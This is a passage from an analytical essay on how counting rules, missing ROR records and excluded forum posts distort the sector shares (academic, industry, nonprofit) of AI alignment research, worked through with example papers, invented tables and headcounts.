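Posting to arXiv is a better way to reach the databases, but it isn't open to everyone. New authors may need an endorsement from an established author, which can be difficult for an independent researcher to get. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section also began requiring survey and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. A forum post that proposes a research agenda could easily count as a position paper.

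Some of these posts may appear in the Alignment Journal, a new journal that has begun soliciting selected papers for review. For a lab that already publishes on its own website, the simplest step is to deposit a PDF of each substantial article in a repository on the day it comes out and include the lab's full name and ROR identifier, if it has one, in the record.

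## How the academic and industry shares change with the rules

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate at which the models chose a misaligned action from 45% to 9%. One of the six authors is independent, and the others come from a nonprofit lab, two universities and a government institute. Depending on the counting rule, the paper can count as entirely academic, a quarter academic or not academic.

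### One paper under five rules

The preprint dated 23 February 2026 prints these affiliations:

| Author | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Cameron Tice | Geodesic Research |
| Puria Radmard | Geodesic Research and University of Cambridge |
| Samuel Ratnam | University of Oxford |
| Andy Kim | Independent |
| David Demitri Africa | UK AI Security Institute |
| Kyle O'Brien | Geodesic Research |

Geodesic Research describes itself as a nonprofit. It began inside Meridian Impact and has been separating from it, so it could easily lack a ROR record. The table shows who gets the credit if a database recognises Geodesic as a nonprofit, and who gets it if Geodesic isn't recognised at all. Fractional counting by author splits Radmard's sixth of the paper equally between Geodesic and Cambridge.

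| Rule | Geodesic typed as nonprofit | Geodesic unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | Nonprofit 1, academia 1, government 1 | Academia 1, government 1 |
| Fractional, by author | Nonprofit 5/12, academia 3/12, government 2/12, unknown 2/12 | Academia 4/12, government 2/12, unknown 6/12 |
| Fractional, by organisation | Nonprofit 1/4, academia 1/2, government 1/4 | Academia 2/3, government 1/3 |
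| First author | Nonprofit 1 | Unknown 1 |
| Academic if any author is at a university | Academia 1 | Academia 1 |

In the second row, losing Geodesic raises academia's credit from 3/12 to 4/12, because the database now has only one affiliation for Radmard and Cambridge gets the whole sixth. If the analyst then leaves out the unknown half of the paper, academia's credit rises to 2/3. If the database doesn't recognise the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) either, academia gets all the credit.

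The last rule gives the same answer in both columns, but only because it would ignore the nonprofit anyway.

Studies need a separate rule for authors with two employers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which compares five companies with six universities, counts one affiliation per author: one of those 11 organisations if the author lists any of them, and otherwise the first affiliation listed. A similar study with Cambridge on its list would count Radmard under academia, while one without Cambridge would count Radmard under Geodesic. If both studies treat Oxford as academic, academia would get 4/12 of the paper in the first study and 2/12 in the second.

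*Alignment Pretraining* also appeared on the Alignment Forum on 21 December 2025, under names that include "Cam", "Puria" and "andyk", which would give matching software very little to use. It is also listed at ICML 2026, so a count that treated the versions separately would include it in both 2025 and 2026. UK AISI lists the paper among its own research, although only one of the six authors gave the institute as an affiliation, and Geodesic also calls it "our" work. Adding up organisations' own publication lists therefore amounts to whole counting.

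### When a tenth becomes the whole

The error can be far larger than in this example. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data keeps a model from learning it. Three of the ten authors listed EleutherAI as their affiliation, five listed UK AISI, and two listed both UK AISI and Oxford.

Fractional counting by author gives government 60% of the paper, nonprofits 30% and academia 10%. But neither UK AISI nor EleutherAI has a confirmed ROR record. If OpenAlex recognises neither, Oxford is the only institution left, and a count based on known affiliations makes the paper 100% academic. The affiliations were the same when O'Brien and colleagues (2026) published the paper at ICLR, so using the conference version wouldn't change the result.

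Classifying the preprint by email address would produce a different error. Its two addresses end in eleuther.ai and mit.edu. Under the rule that Maganur and Kejriwal used for unclear cases, the first would count as industry and the second as academic. The paper would look like a collaboration between a company and a university, although the two authors with those addresses listed a nonprofit and a government institute as their affiliations.

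The method in *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* could classify the same lab as either academic or industry. The study extracted 25,581 distinct affiliation strings from conference PDFs and matched 22,408 of them to ROR. Only the ROR type "company" counts as industry, so a nonprofit with a matching record is counted as academic.

For names without a match, the study combined three automatic tests:

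- **Keywords:** a name not on an existing list of labelled institutions is academic if it contains a string such as "Universi", "School" or "Department", and industry if it doesn't.
- **Web search:** addresses containing .edu, .ac or .gov among the top three results point to academia.
- **A trained classifier:** it judges from the words in the name.

"Geodesic Research" and "EleutherAI" contain none of the keywords, so the keyword test would classify them as industry. If the other two tests did too, nobody would check the result, because people reviewed only names on which the tests disagreed. Getting a ROR record could therefore move a nonprofit lab from industry to academia, though neither label is right.

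### A hundred outputs

The same choices add up across a whole field. Suppose a field produces 100 alignment outputs in a year, each by authors from a single sector. "Papers" includes conference papers and preprints.

| Who wrote it | Papers with a known affiliation | Papers without one | Posts and web articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 28 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Companies | 14 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
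| Nonprofits | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Government institutes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Independents | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

The following shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They are what an analyst would get by starting with everything and then simplifying.

| What the analyst keeps | Outputs | Academia | Industry | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
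| Papers only | 75 | 51% | 23% | 16% |
| Papers with a known affiliation | 50 | 56% | 28% | 12% |
| Of those, only university and company papers | 42 | 67% | 33% | None |

Academia's share rises from 40% to 67%, although every step is common practice and easy to defend. If the last step groups nonprofits and government with academia instead of dropping them, academia's share is 72% and industry's is 28%.

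Excluding the posts lowers industry's share, and excluding the papers classed as unknown raises it. Under the second grouping, the share starts at 25% and ends at 28%, although the exclusions remove 44% of the companies' outputs, 30% of the universities' and 70% of the nonprofits'. An analyst who compared only industry's starting and final shares could therefore underestimate the effect of the missing data.

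The ratio of university to company outputs also changes with the classification rules. It is 1.6 at the start and 2 at the end, or about 2.6 if universities are also credited with the work of nonprofits and government.

### Who writes the missing items

Whether a sector gains or loses from an omission depends on how much of the omitted material it wrote. Let *s* be its share of all outputs, *r* the fraction of outputs removed, and *q* its share of the removed ones. Its new share is

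(*s* − *rq*) / (1 − *r*).

Removing a group of outputs raises a sector's share if the sector wrote a smaller share of that group than of all outputs, and lowers it if the sector wrote a larger share. In the example, companies wrote 25% of all outputs but 32% of the posts, which make up a quarter of the outputs. Removing the posts therefore reduces the company share to (0.25 − 0.25 × 0.32) / 0.75 = 22.7%. Companies wrote only 12% of the papers without an affiliation, so removing those papers as well raises their share.

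The effect of leaving out posts on the nonprofit and company shares depends on how many of the posts each sector wrote. The next table keeps every sector's total the same and changes only the split of the 25 posts between companies and nonprofits.

| Posts by companies | Posts by nonprofits | Industry's share of papers | Nonprofits' share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 31% | 8% |
| 8 | 8 | 23% | 16% |
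| 13 | 3 | 16% | 23% |

If companies write most of the posts, a database of papers understates industry's share and slightly overstates that of nonprofits, whose true share is 20%. Academia's share of papers is 51% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which case applies.

There is some evidence that bibliometric databases miss company research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex when it collected its data in 2025, and had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from their websites. Dividing credit by author gave Anthropic 62 papers on generative AI. Leaving them out would have raised academia's share of the study's safety papers from 63% to at most 69%, which assumes that all 62 were about safety.

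Some of those papers were probably on arXiv, which OpenAlex covers, so they may have been in OpenAlex without a link to Anthropic. A search by institution would have missed the papers whether they were unlinked or absent.

### Named lists of organisations

*Real-World Gaps* avoided automatic organisation types by choosing organisations by name, then used a language model to decide which papers were about safety and reliability. Before dividing credit, the team had 795 academic papers and 383 corporate ones, a split of 67% to 33%. Fractional counting reduced the academic total by 45% and the corporate total by 33%, so academia's share fell to 63%.

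The main weakness is that the result depends on which institutions are on the list. The six universities averaged 73 safety papers each after fractional counting. Adding a seventh with that many papers would bring academia's share back to 67%, undoing the effect of the counting rule. The list also has only American universities. The study probably understates companies' share as well, because the team didn't collect papers from Meta's website.

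Counting citations instead of papers can greatly change industry's share. Companies had 30% of the study's generative AI papers after fractional counting, but 60% of the citations. The 60% omits most of the credit for one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, because the data contained only an earlier version with no citation count. Citations measure attention and can't replace a count of who does the work, so readers who see that "industry dominates" need to know whether the claim refers to papers or citations.

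A longer list of organizations can cover more of the field. The list in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* includes the Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research and Apart Research, none of which would appear in a comparison of large companies and universities. It also includes university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. But a search limited to well-known safety groups would find nearly everything they publish and miss a professor elsewhere who writes one alignment paper a year, so it would probably understate academia's share.

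### Reviews of company research

Reviewers who read companies' publications can catch work that databases miss, but their totals depend heavily on what they include. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The version on its publisher's website has 61 papers, while another version has 80, or 31% more, for the same companies and period. Combining each total with the same count of university papers would give noticeably different industry shares.

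*How much of AI labs research is safety* collected posts automatically and found a falling share of safety research on Anthropic's blog. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which the study hadn't searched, and listed 15 examples. The study had only 86 Anthropic posts in total, so the omission could account for some or all of the apparent decline. The study's author agreed to add the blog in a new version.

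Another reader pointed out that companies rarely publish the work that makes their leading models more capable, but they publish safety research and, in Google DeepMind's case, a lot of science. The safety share of a company's publications is therefore a poor guide to the safety share of its work, and better data collection can't fix this. The problem also affects comparisons between sectors, though less so, since university groups have less reason than companies to keep results private.

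These reviews are most useful for checking a sector share. An analyst could look up each of the 61 papers in OpenAlex and count how many the database links to the right company. This would take perhaps a day and would give a direct estimate of how much company safety research an institution search misses.

### Headcounts

Counting people gives very different shares. The 2025 headcount discussed in the section on independent researchers lists staff at 70 technical safety organisations but doesn't sort the organisations by sector. One of them, Apart Research, appears twice, with 10 workers in one row and 40 in the other. Removing the smaller entry and the organisations that had closed leaves 614 full-time workers. A rough sort by type gives the following:

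| Sector | Full-time workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and similar groups | 264 | 43% |
| Companies | 163 | 27% |
| University groups | 136 | 22% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |

Apollo Research counts as a nonprofit here, which it was in 2025. A few of the smallest groups could be in the wrong row, but moving them would not change the order.

If an analyst counted only universities and companies, academia would have 45% of the workers. Academia had 63% of the safety papers in *Real-World Gaps*. The two sources define safety differently and cover different organisations, so its higher share of papers doesn't show that academics write more papers per person.

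The headcount probably understates universities by a wide margin. It counts people at organisations known for AI safety, and a CHAI researcher commented that much of the work happens in places that don't describe themselves that way. The researcher also put CHAI's technical staff at about 18, while the list has 10, and noted that Chinese groups were largely missing. If the true number of university workers were twice the number counted, universities would have 36% of the total and nonprofits 35%.

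The figure for nonprofits may also overstate how much research they do, because it includes 48 people at MATS, the research centre Constellation and a similar centre in London, which largely train or host other researchers. Without them, nonprofits would still have 38% of the workers. The figures would have to be very inaccurate for nonprofits to be a minor part of the field, as they appear to be in charts of AI research as a whole.

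For a funder who wants to know where alignment researchers work, a headcount, even a rough one, is more useful than a count of papers. Assessing the published evidence requires a count of papers, but groups that publish little, or mostly on the web, will look small in it.

### Cheap repairs to a chart

Publishing the table that converts organisation types to sectors takes almost no effort and lets readers undo a classification choice they disagree with, although it doesn't correct any errors. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration* does this well. It lists ROR's eight types and states that only companies count as industry, so readers know that its "academia" includes hospitals, government agencies and nonprofits. The AI Index would be much easier to compare with other sources if it had a similar table.

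Showing the unknown papers in the chart takes just as little work, because the analyst must already have identified them to remove them. In the invented field, a chart of all 75 papers would give academia 37%, industry 19%, nonprofits 8%, government 3% and unknown 33%. These shares look less impressive than the 56% for academia and 28% for industry with the unknown papers removed, but a reader can see that a third of the papers could change the result. This would be the most valuable change to the AI Index, where academia's share could be anywhere from about 41% to 81%.

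Neither repair tells anyone where the missing papers came from. For that, someone has to improve the data.

### Adding ROR records

Requesting a ROR record is free, and a lab needs to do it only once. OpenAlex lists every distinct affiliation string, with the number of works that use it and the institutions the software matched to it. A lab can search that list for its own name in a few minutes to check for a matching problem before requesting a record.

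A new ROR record helps only if the affiliation text reached the database. It can also make sector shares less accurate while other errors remain. Suppose that in the invented field, the seven unknown papers by nonprofits and government institutes are unknown because their organisations have no ROR record, while those by universities and companies are unknown because their affiliation text is missing. Adding the missing records would bring the number of papers with a known affiliation to 57.

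| Repair | Academia | Industry | Nonprofits | Government | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 28% | 12% | 4% | Left out |
| ROR records added | 49% | 25% | 21% | 5% | Left out |
| Every byline read | 51% | 23% | 16% | 4% | 7% |

Nonprofits' share rises from 12% to 21%, above the true 16%, because the repair restores all of their papers while 13 university and company papers are still missing. Analysts can still use ROR, but they shouldn't count a jump in the nonprofit share after a batch of new records as growth, and they should keep showing the unknown papers until they have also dealt with missing text.

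### Reading the papers

Extracting affiliations from the papers is the most thorough fix, since it can recover text that publishers never passed on. It also distinguishes an author who wrote "Independent" from one whose affiliation a database lost. The PDF study matched 88% of its distinct affiliation strings to ROR automatically. Sorting 1,842 organisations by hand took four people about 35 hours, or a little over a minute per organisation if that is their combined total.

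Language models could reduce the work further, but someone still has to check the results because bylines are easy to misread. The *Alignment Pretraining* preprint marks Radmard with a small "12", meaning affiliations 1 and 2, and a program that read this as twelve would find no matching affiliation. A sensible procedure would be to have the model copy each author's affiliations exactly and to assign sectors from a published list, so that a person can check the two steps separately.

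At a minute per paper, reading the roughly 45,000 safety articles that the Emerging Technology Observatory found for 2018 to 2023 would take 750 hours, while reading a random sample of 400 would take less than seven. If half the papers in the sample were academic, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way, far less than the uncertainty that unknown affiliations add to most published charts. The sample would be less useful for a small sector. If nonprofits wrote 5% of the papers, it would contain only about 20 of theirs, so anyone studying nonprofit labs would also need to look up their papers by name.

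When a forum post gives only a username, the easiest way to find the author's affiliation is often to check a later paper on the same work, as with *Alignment Pretraining*. If there is no later paper, the analyst may have to ask the author.
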